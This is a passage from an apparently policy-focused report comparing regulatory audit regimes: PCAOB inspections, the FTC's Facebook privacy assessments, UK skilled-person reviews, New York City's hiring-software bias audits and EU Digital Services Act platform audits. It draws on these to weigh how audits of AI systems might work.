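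The Act's larger innovation was a permanent check on the auditors of listed companies, who had previously relied mostly on reviews by one another. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), as a non-profit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets auditing standards. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and approves its rules and budget. A levy that falls mainly on listed companies funds the board, so its inspectors do not depend on fees from the firms they inspect. The board published its first inspection reports in August 2004, two years after the Act. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation wanted a similar board for AI.

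### What the inspectors have found

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. According to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), it selects audits largely by risk, with some chosen at random. The most serious category of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. The table combines figures from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

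| Year of inspection | Big Four | Six largest US firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | | |
| 2021 | 16% | | |
| 2022 | 26% | | |
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 13% | 23% |

These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. Accounts can also be correct even when the audit is deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a response from the audit profession, cautions that inspection findings are not meant to assess a firm comprehensively. Even so, in 2023, two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors judged that Big Four auditors had lacked enough evidence when they signed more than a quarter of the opinions inspected.

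EY attributes the fall in its rate, from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer (2026), a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects instead in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* that the regulator has become more lenient. Kramer notes that the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Had the earlier trend continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025. It fell from 20 to 8 per cent instead, and Kramer calculates the odds that this was due to chance at about 1 in 14,000.

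That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the fall could still reflect better audits, softer inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report before the board, and may then ask the SEC to review the final one. The law keeps these exchanges secret. Kramer suggests that the reports' unusually scattered dates may mean some firms won changes, but concedes that this is speculation. Rates also fell sharply at small American firms, which have little political influence, so favouritism towards the Big Four cannot be the whole explanation. Outside the United States, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a slight rise in findings by audit regulators worldwide in 2025.

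Inspection adds a further delay to a yearly audit. The PCAOB published the six largest firms' 2024 results on 31 March 2025, but did not publish their 2025 results until 13 August 2026. An investor may have traded on a company's accounts for more than a year before learning how often its auditor's work fell short, and the public reports do not name the companies involved.

A bad inspection can damage the audit firm's finances and reputation. The board initially withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls and publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) did in two cases that September. It can also fine firms and individuals. Penalties in auditing cases came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement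 Activity* (2026).

The board is now reconsidering how much outside checking the firms need. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). That might direct inspectors to the right audits sooner, but it would give the firms some influence over where inspectors look. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement adopted in 2024 that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November 2026 it set a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

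## Reviews that a regulator orders for one company

Company law and securities law require audits of whole classes of companies. Some regulators can also use existing powers to order an audit of a single company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, ordered one of Facebook in 2012. Britain's financial regulators ordered 45 such audits in their latest financial year.

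### The FTC's order against Facebook

The FTC accused Facebook, now called Meta, of deceiving users when it said they could keep their data private. Facebook agreed to settle in 2011, and the FTC issued the final order on 27 July 2012. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional audit it every two years for twenty years. In reply to a member of the public who wanted a fine instead, the FTC (2012) explained that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the original conduct and that Facebook would be liable for such penalties only if it broke the order.

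FTC officials expected thorough audits. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) recounts that one official, Jim Kohm, predicted each audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, and by April 2019 the FTC had published three of PwC's reports, with dozens of pages redacted. All three concluded that Facebook's privacy programme was working, according to Fortune (2019).

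### What PwC's assessment missed

One of those reports covered the two years to 11 February 2017. In PwC's opinion, Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. But CBS News reported that Facebook's executives learned in December 2015, ten months into the period, that Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining firm, had misappropriated users' information. The firm's data covered up to 87 million people, and Facebook did not tell them at the time.

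The public copy of the report does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC either. More than half of its 54 pages are fully redacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). TechNadu's *Federal Trade Commission Audit Cleared Facebook’s Privacy Policies In 2017*, a second-hand account, reports Facebook's explanation that it did not mention the matter because it did not see a privacy violation on its own part. If that is right, PwC's view of the affair depended on the judgement of the company it was auditing.

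The audit method made this kind of gap likely. Gray explains that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar FTC order, both chose a form of audit called attestation. Managers write assertions about the company's privacy programme and list the controls meant to make each one true. The auditor then looks for evidence that those controls exist and operate. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reported that PwC's opinion on Facebook was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

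The company had therefore written the criteria for its own audit. Google's auditors checked seven points that Gray considers too vague or repetitive to mean anything, including that Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray also quotes a security expert who distinguishes checking that a company has a policy against weak passwords from trying to set up an account with one. Gray notes that most FTC privacy cases come from problems that the company overlooked or did not properly disclose to consumers, and an auditor who starts from management's own description will rarely find those.

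The assessment's scope was also narrow. Facebook (2018) told the FTC, in reply to questions about companies it had acquired during the audit period, that the order limited what the assessment had to cover. Facebook may well have operated the controls on its managers' list as described. If so, PwC's opinion was accurate about those controls, but the FTC could learn little from it about what outside developers were doing with users' data.

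In July 2019 the US government filed a complaint that contradicted PwC's conclusion. It alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks, and had misrepresented both users' control over their data and what it made available to third parties. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), and paid a $5 billion penalty. The 2012 order was enforceable, but enforcing it took an FTC investigation, and none of PwC's published reports had given the FTC an adverse finding to act on.

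### What changed in 2019

The new order that the FTC (2019) negotiated still lets Facebook choose its auditor, called the assessor, but an FTC official and a new committee of directors independent of management must both approve the choice. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without a majority vote of that committee. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present.

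Larger changes concern the evidence:

- No finding may rest primarily on management's assertions. The assessor must identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding, and explain why they are sufficient.
- The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme as well as judge whether it works.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and may not misrepresent any.
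- The assessor must keep its working documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request. It cannot withhold them as confidential or as trade secrets.
- When Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, then send updates every 30 days until it has fixed the problem.

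The last of these directly addresses the Cambridge Analytica failure, because the duty to report an incident now applies whether or not Facebook considers itself at fault. The order also requires that if Facebook revises a safeguard during an audit period, the assessor must judge each version for the time it was in use.

Facebook engages its own auditor under both orders, so control of the auditor would score 2 out of 3 for each on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. The new order improves the quality of the evidence, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. Swift (2021) obtained parts of the first report under the new order and found the redactions too extensive to judge whether Facebook was complying (*Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

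### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators order a report on a firm from an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in the Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses this power mainly to examine firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, uses it mainly to examine the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The expert may be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or a technical specialist. Typical reasons for a review include signs of money laundering, doubts about a firm's financial returns or the launch of a new computer system.

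The FCA sets the scope of every review, whereas Facebook set the scope of its own under the 2012 order. The FCA usually discusses the plan with the firm first, then sends a written notice with the questions, the form of the report and a timetable. The FCA rulebook chapter *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* (2025) sets out two ways to appoint the expert.

Usually the firm proposes an expert and signs the contract once the FCA approves the choice. The FCA can instead nominate the expert or give the firm a shortlist. The expert reports through the firm, which can normally comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. To limit the firm's influence, the contract must allow the expert to give the FCA drafts and working papers on request and to tell the FCA about suspected serious breaches. The FCA can enforce those terms itself, and the firm cannot change them without the FCA's consent.

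The FCA may instead contract the expert directly, and then receives the report from the expert rather than through the firm. Its rulebook gives three examples of when it might do this: when it needs the information urgently, when the matter is sensitive, and when one review covers several firms. The firm under review pays whether it or the FCA contracts the expert.

| Year 2025/26 | Reviews ordered | Firm contracted the expert | Regulator contracted the expert | Cost |
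|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 31 | 26 | 5 | £47.6 million for the 19 reviews completed that year |
| PRA | 14 | 14 | 0 | £7.0 million, partly estimated, for the 14 ordered |

The figures come from the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* and the PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26*. The PRA had ordered 28 reviews the year before and contracted five of them itself. Direct contracts have remained rare since. The FCA ordered eight reviews between April and June 2026 and contracted none of them itself, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, while the PRA ordered four in the quarter to 31 May and contracted one itself.

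The costs of completed reviews vary widely around the FCA's average of £2.5 million. A review of one insurance broker cost £257,940, and reviews of two insurers cost £366,844 together, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. A firm pays for its review even if the expert finds nothing wrong.

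A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The FCA may use it to design a repair plan or compensation for customers, or may open a formal investigation. The FCA publishes little about the reviews' findings. In 2013 it rejected requests for more information about their outcomes, citing confidentiality, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA rejects calls for increased transparency on s 166 reviews* (2013).

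The experts' independence is therefore hard to test. In most cases the company under review picks and pays the expert, as in Gujarat before the reform, and no one routinely repeats the expert's work. The FCA can approve a company's existing auditor to save money, although under its rulebook it should consider whether the expert would be judging their own earlier work. But an expert who wants more of these contracts needs the FCA's approval for each one. Only 11 firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews in 2025/26, so one that became known for leniency on the regulator's questions could lose a good deal of work. Auditors in Gujarat had no comparable reason to please the pollution board, which hardly used their reports.

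### How long these audits take

The FTC's 2012 order led to a report fairly quickly. Facebook submitted PwC's initial assessment on 22 April 2013, nearly nine months after the order (Facebook, 2013). The auditors had spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings.

The 2019 settlement took much longer to produce a report, and the assessor caused little of the delay. The government filed the settlement on 24 July 2019, but a court did not approve it until 23 April 2020, and the FTC issued its order four days later. Facebook then had 180 days to set up the new programme, the initial assessment had to cover the programme's first 180 days, and the assessor had another 60 days to finish. Those periods add up to 14 months, and the report dates from June 2021. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, announced on Facebook's behalf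 that the FTC, the Department of Justice and the directors' committee had received it.

Set-up therefore took almost two years, although the FTC needed no new law and the assessor's final report was due within two months after the period it covered. Later assessments cover two years each. Without the separate rule on incidents, the FTC might not learn about a problem that arose in the first month of a period until more than two years later, even if the assessor wrote the report promptly.

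Section 166 reviews avoid most of this set-up time because the power, the rules and a panel of approved experts already exist. The only official figures on how long they take are old. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA (2014) gave an average of 169 working days (about eight months) for 32 reviews of insurance companies and 128 (about six months) for six reviews of insurance brokers. These figures run from the draft notice to the final report, so they include the time spent agreeing the scope and appointing the expert. The averages leave out reviews that were still in progress, so they are probably too low, since the longest reviews were the least likely to have finished.

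An eight-month review may be acceptable for a bank's money laundering controls, which change slowly, but an AI developer might release several new versions of a model in that time. The FCA can ask for interim reports and set an earlier deadline in urgent cases, but it has not published how long its urgent reviews take.

### Ofcom's power over online platforms

Britain has since given a similar power to Ofcom, its communications regulator. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires online services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint a skilled person to help it investigate a possible breach. It can also seek a report on how likely a service is to break the rules and how to prevent that, but only if it considers the service may be at risk. A platform needs no skilled person until Ofcom acts, whereas the largest platforms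 in the European Union must be audited every year.

An Ofcom technology notice can require a service to use approved software to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Under section 122 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must appoint an expert and obtain a report on whether the notice is justified and what it should require before issuing it.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) traces the Act to a government consultation paper of 2017, more than six years before it passed. Section 104 has been in force since January 2024, but Ofcom does not appear to have announced any appointment under it by December 2026. Ofcom may have made appointments privately, since regulators often keep such reviews confidential.

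Technology notices have needed further preparation. Ofcom was due to finish its guidance on them by April 2026, according to SCL's *Ofcom updates on implementation timetable for Online Safety Act 2023*. The government also had to publish minimum standards of accuracy before anyone could accredit software as meeting them. A regulator with a standing power over AI systems, such as the European Commission with its power to evaluate AI models, could face a similar delay if it had no agreed tests or qualified testers when it wanted to use that power.

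The audit a regulator gets may also depend on which auditors are available. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms could impose their standard methods on audits of algorithms, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken more ambitious technical work. There is a precedent at Facebook, where PwC applied an accountant's attestation to a question about where users' data had gone.

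## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit from every employer that uses certain software to screen candidates for a job or promotion, but each employer judges whether the law covers its software. Ofcom and Britain's financial regulators, by contrast, choose which companies to examine. When New York began enforcing the law in July 2023, it became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

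### From the vote to enforcement

The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to write rules on what an audit should contain. It received so many comments that it postponed enforcement until 15 April 2023, according to *NYC Delays Enforcement of Its Law*, from the trade association 4A's. Law and the Workplace's *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023) reported that the department issued final rules on 6 April and moved enforcement to 5 July. Enforcement therefore began almost 20 months after the law passed. Within a month, Wright and colleagues had found 19 published audits, 14 from employers and five from software vendors, which the law does not bind.

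New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using a hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500 each, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

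An audit is valid for one year from its date, and the rules do not require a new one when the vendor changes its model. Auditors must normally use records of how the tool has treated real candidates, but the rules set no limit on how old those records may be. An audit from last month can therefore describe a version of the tool that the vendor has already replaced.

### Calculating the impact ratio

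The auditor compares how often candidates of each sex, of each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two get through the stage at which the employer uses the tool. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who move forward. The impact ratio sets that rate against the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

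In an example from DCWP's rules, 412 of 797 white candidates (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black candidates (43.6 per cent) move forward. White candidates have the highest selection rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black candidates is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 does not mention this rule and sets no pass mark.

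One person's result can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, giving them a ratio of 0.79 against white men, the group with the highest selection rate. If one more woman had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. These 17 women make up less than 1 per cent, so an auditor could omit the only ratio in the example below 0.8.

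Some tools score candidates instead of giving a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This share is a poor guide if the employer interviews only the top few, because two groups could be equally likely to beat the median, for a perfect ratio of 1.0, while one of them has nobody in the top tenth.

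The required calculation does not cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group. The calculation also excludes candidates whose sex or race the employer did not record (250 in the city's example), and the auditor may not use software to infer the missing details.

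Employers that use the same software may share one audit of their pooled data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. If one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the ratio of its selection rate for women to its rate for men is 0.5. If another selects 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, the pooled rates are 50 per cent for men and 45.8 per cent for women, and both employers could post the pooled ratio of 0.92.

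The arithmetic is quick. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate it. They list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the remaining problems.

### Who picks the auditor and supplies the data

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, unless the vendor commissions an audit that its customers can use. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give this arrangement 2 out of 3 for control of the auditor, the same grade they give most outside audits of algorithms.

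DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). New York therefore lacks the accreditation that Raji and colleagues found in comparable American schemes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

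Employers usually lease their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's model or training data. This lack of access may matter less here than in other audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models that treated two groups differently to varying degrees, then tested how accurately simulated auditors could estimate the gap. Extra data and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the models' inner workings did. The models were far simpler than commercial software and ran on synthetic data, but the result suggests that an auditor of hiring software should worry most about the data, which in New York come from the employer or the vendor. An employer can leave out a region or a period, though DCWP's guidance says the audit should explain why.

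### The employer decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interviewer's rating needs no audit, but a competitor that gives the same software's score slightly more weight does. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law does not require employers to tell the city what they have decided.

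In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and candidate notices posted by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, asked the employers for corrections, and ended up with 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops, warehouses and other employers whose staff have fewer formal qualifications.

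The 95 per cent of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the legal definition, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted an audit where the students did not look, or commissioned one and not published it. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

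The audits that employers published were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers had also omitted a fifth of the ratios under the 2 per cent exemption, mostly those for indigenous groups. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

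Employers have a clear motive to hide poor audit results. Local Law 144 does not require them to fix or abandon a tool that fails the four-fifths rule, but a published ratio can become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. The published ratios are consistent with employers hiding poor results but do not prove it, since employers with fairer tools may also have been more willing to commission audits. Illinois has since regulated the outcome directly, and its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

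### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had waited for complaints instead of looking for violations. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company.

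The low number of complaints does not show that violations are rare, because a candidate who gets no notice may never learn that software was involved. Candidates who wanted to complain could also struggle to reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff test-called 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them judge the audits. DLA Piper's account implies that every company in the sample had published an audit. If so, even a perfect review would have missed the companies that published nothing.

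The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, became its commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But as of December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law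 144.

### Finding a missing audit

When nobody looks for missing reports, a mandatory audit works much like an optional one, because employers with good results can publish them and the others can publish nothing at little risk. New York's audits are in one respect less informative than the optional audits of British company accounts. A lender could see that a company had dropped its audit, but a job seeker cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses hiring software at all.

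The mandate has still created a market for auditors and made some audit results public. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. They also conclude that the published audits cannot show whether discrimination has fallen.

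To find missing audits, a regulator needs to know who owes one, and DCWP has no register of employers that use hiring software. Gujarat's pollution board could identify factories, so researchers could count those that filed no report. DCWP has similar information about employment agencies, which must register. In February 2026 it sent compliance notices to more than 270 agencies in one week, as part of a separate campaign against exploitative ones (DCWP, 2026).

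Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any software that scores or ranks candidates, however much weight the employer gives the result, which would stop employers from avoiding the audit by describing their hiring process differently. They also suggest a common repository of audits in a standard format. This would make published results easier to find and compare but would not identify employers that filed nothing. Software vendors know their customers, but the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere. The European Union avoids this problem with large online platforms because its regulator names each platform that must have an audit and receives the reports.

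## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in October 2022, regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and the risks their designs create. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates each of these services by name, and Article 37 of the DSA then requires the service to be audited at least once a year.

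*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, one of the accounting firms that carry out the audits, counts 19 services that had to be audited in the first round and 25 in the second. Only the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025. The Commission had designated both only in mid-2024, so they may not have been late.

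### What Article 37 requires

The service pays for the audit, which covers its duties under the DSA and any of the Act's voluntary codes of conduct it has joined. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the European Commission's detailed rules for these audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor also gives an overall opinion on the same scale, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

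A company given a less than positive audit opinion has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a reply setting out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must establish the breach itself.

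Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the text of Article 37, gives three specific rules on independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- The auditor may not audit the same company under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row.
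- The fee may not depend on the result.

The company still chooses its auditor. It checks for itself whether a candidate is independent and competent, since the DSA provides for no accreditation, and then negotiates the contract. The European Commission's rules forbid the company to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions and require it to give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test systems. The contract must be annexed to the report. But the company can replace a strict auditor after one year, while an auditor that satisfies it can earn fees for up to ten years, compared with a limit of three years in Gujarat.

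### How old the evidence is

X (formerly Twitter) hired FTI Consulting for its first audit and the accounting firm BDO for its second. The dates of the first audit come from X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) and *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). The dates of the second come from X's reply (2025) to BDO's recommendations.

| | First audit | Second audit |
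|---|---|---|
| Start of audited period | 24 August 2023 | 24 August 2024 |
| End of audited period | 23 August 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| Auditor's report | 27 August 2024 | 1 September 2025 |
| X's reply | 27 September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Publication | End of 2024 | Late November 2025 |
| Age of earliest conduct at publication | 15 to 16 months | 15 months |
| Age of latest conduct at publication | 3 to 4 months | 5 months |

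FTI worked quickly. It started on 17 March 2024, about six weeks after the Commission's rules appeared in the EU's official journal, and reported just over five months later, four days after the audited year ended. Much of the delay came from the length of the audited period and the wait for publication, since the DSA gives companies up to three months to publish a report after receiving it. Set-up, from the adoption of the law to FTI's report, took 22 months.

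The audited period can also end well before the report becomes public. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, so the most recent conduct in it was about half a year old at publication.

A yearly audit can miss a feature that a platform launches and withdraws between reports. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring platforms to assess systemic risks before releasing a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after skipping that step. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that at least three first-round auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to make such an assessment. The auditors did not identify any particular launch that should have had one.

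### What the auditors concluded

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

In the second round, 19 of the 23 published reports had a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. In the first round, only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

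Conclusions on individual obligations were much more favourable:

| Conclusion on an obligation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results differ because a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. X's first audit listed 78 obligations under the DSA. If each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, a platform would avoid a negative overall opinion less than one time in a hundred (0.94^78 = 0.008). The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one late notice from one with serious failings.

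The percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor declined to reach a conclusion, and those were often the contentious ones. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion in 17 to 18 per cent of cases on the main duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The figure was 24 per cent for the duty to give researchers access to public data. KPMG attributes most of the missing conclusions at Facebook and Instagram to Commission investigations, and those at the clothing retailer Zalando to insufficient evidence.

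Negative conclusions may have fallen because platforms fixed problems, but four platforms were also new to the second round, and X had changed to a less critical auditor. The share of negative conclusions on manipulative design fell from roughly 26 to 5 per cent, but the share rose from 15 to 43 per cent on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision.

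### How much the auditors tested

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) studied how auditors described their sampling in the first-round reports. EY gave the most detail. It typically checked 25 cases from a population of more than 250 and, if it found an exception, at least 15 more. For smaller populations it checked 10 per cent, with a minimum of five cases. KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less about how they chose their samples. Deloitte used mathematical models to set sample sizes but did not name them. In Zalando's audit, one test used 16 notices.

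A sample of 25 can easily miss a common fault. If a platform leaves required information out of one in every 20 notices it sends to users, a random sample of 25 notices has a 28 per cent chance (0.95^25) of including no faulty ones. If one notice in ten is faulty, the chance is still 7 per cent. A small sample may be enough to test an automated process that works the same way every time, but it is weak evidence about decisions on users' posts, which can vary with the language, the subject and the moderator.

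Sekwenz and colleagues propose drawing separate samples of content for each risk. The samples would cover every EU country and its languages, as well as periods such as the run-up to an election. At least two people would independently judge each item against a written guide, and the auditor would report how often they agreed. A team of experts would settle disagreements. The method would cost more than checking 25 notices, but it would test whether a platform's decisions were right as well as whether it had a procedure for making them.

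The timing of a sample matters too. An earlier study they cite found that about 2 per cent of posts on Twitter became unavailable to outside researchers each month. At that rate, an auditor who sampled only posts still online at the end of the year would miss about a fifth of the year's oldest posts, including many that the platform had removed for breaking its rules. Auditors under the DSA can avoid this problem by asking the company for deleted material.

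*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) criticises the auditors for avoiding questions of law. EY's contract with Meta for the Facebook audit excluded legal interpretation. EY copied the wording of the DSA as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For instance, Meta counted a decision on a user's complaint as "timely" if made within 72 hours. It treated users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention this.

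In PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook, the company supplied the standard by which it was judged. The DSA audits have the same weakness, partly because the European Commission's rules base the audit criteria on the benchmarks that the audited company uses. Holznagel argues that this can only mean measurements compatible with the DSA, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the company's own reading of it. FTI came closer to setting its own standard when it ran readability tests on X's terms of service.

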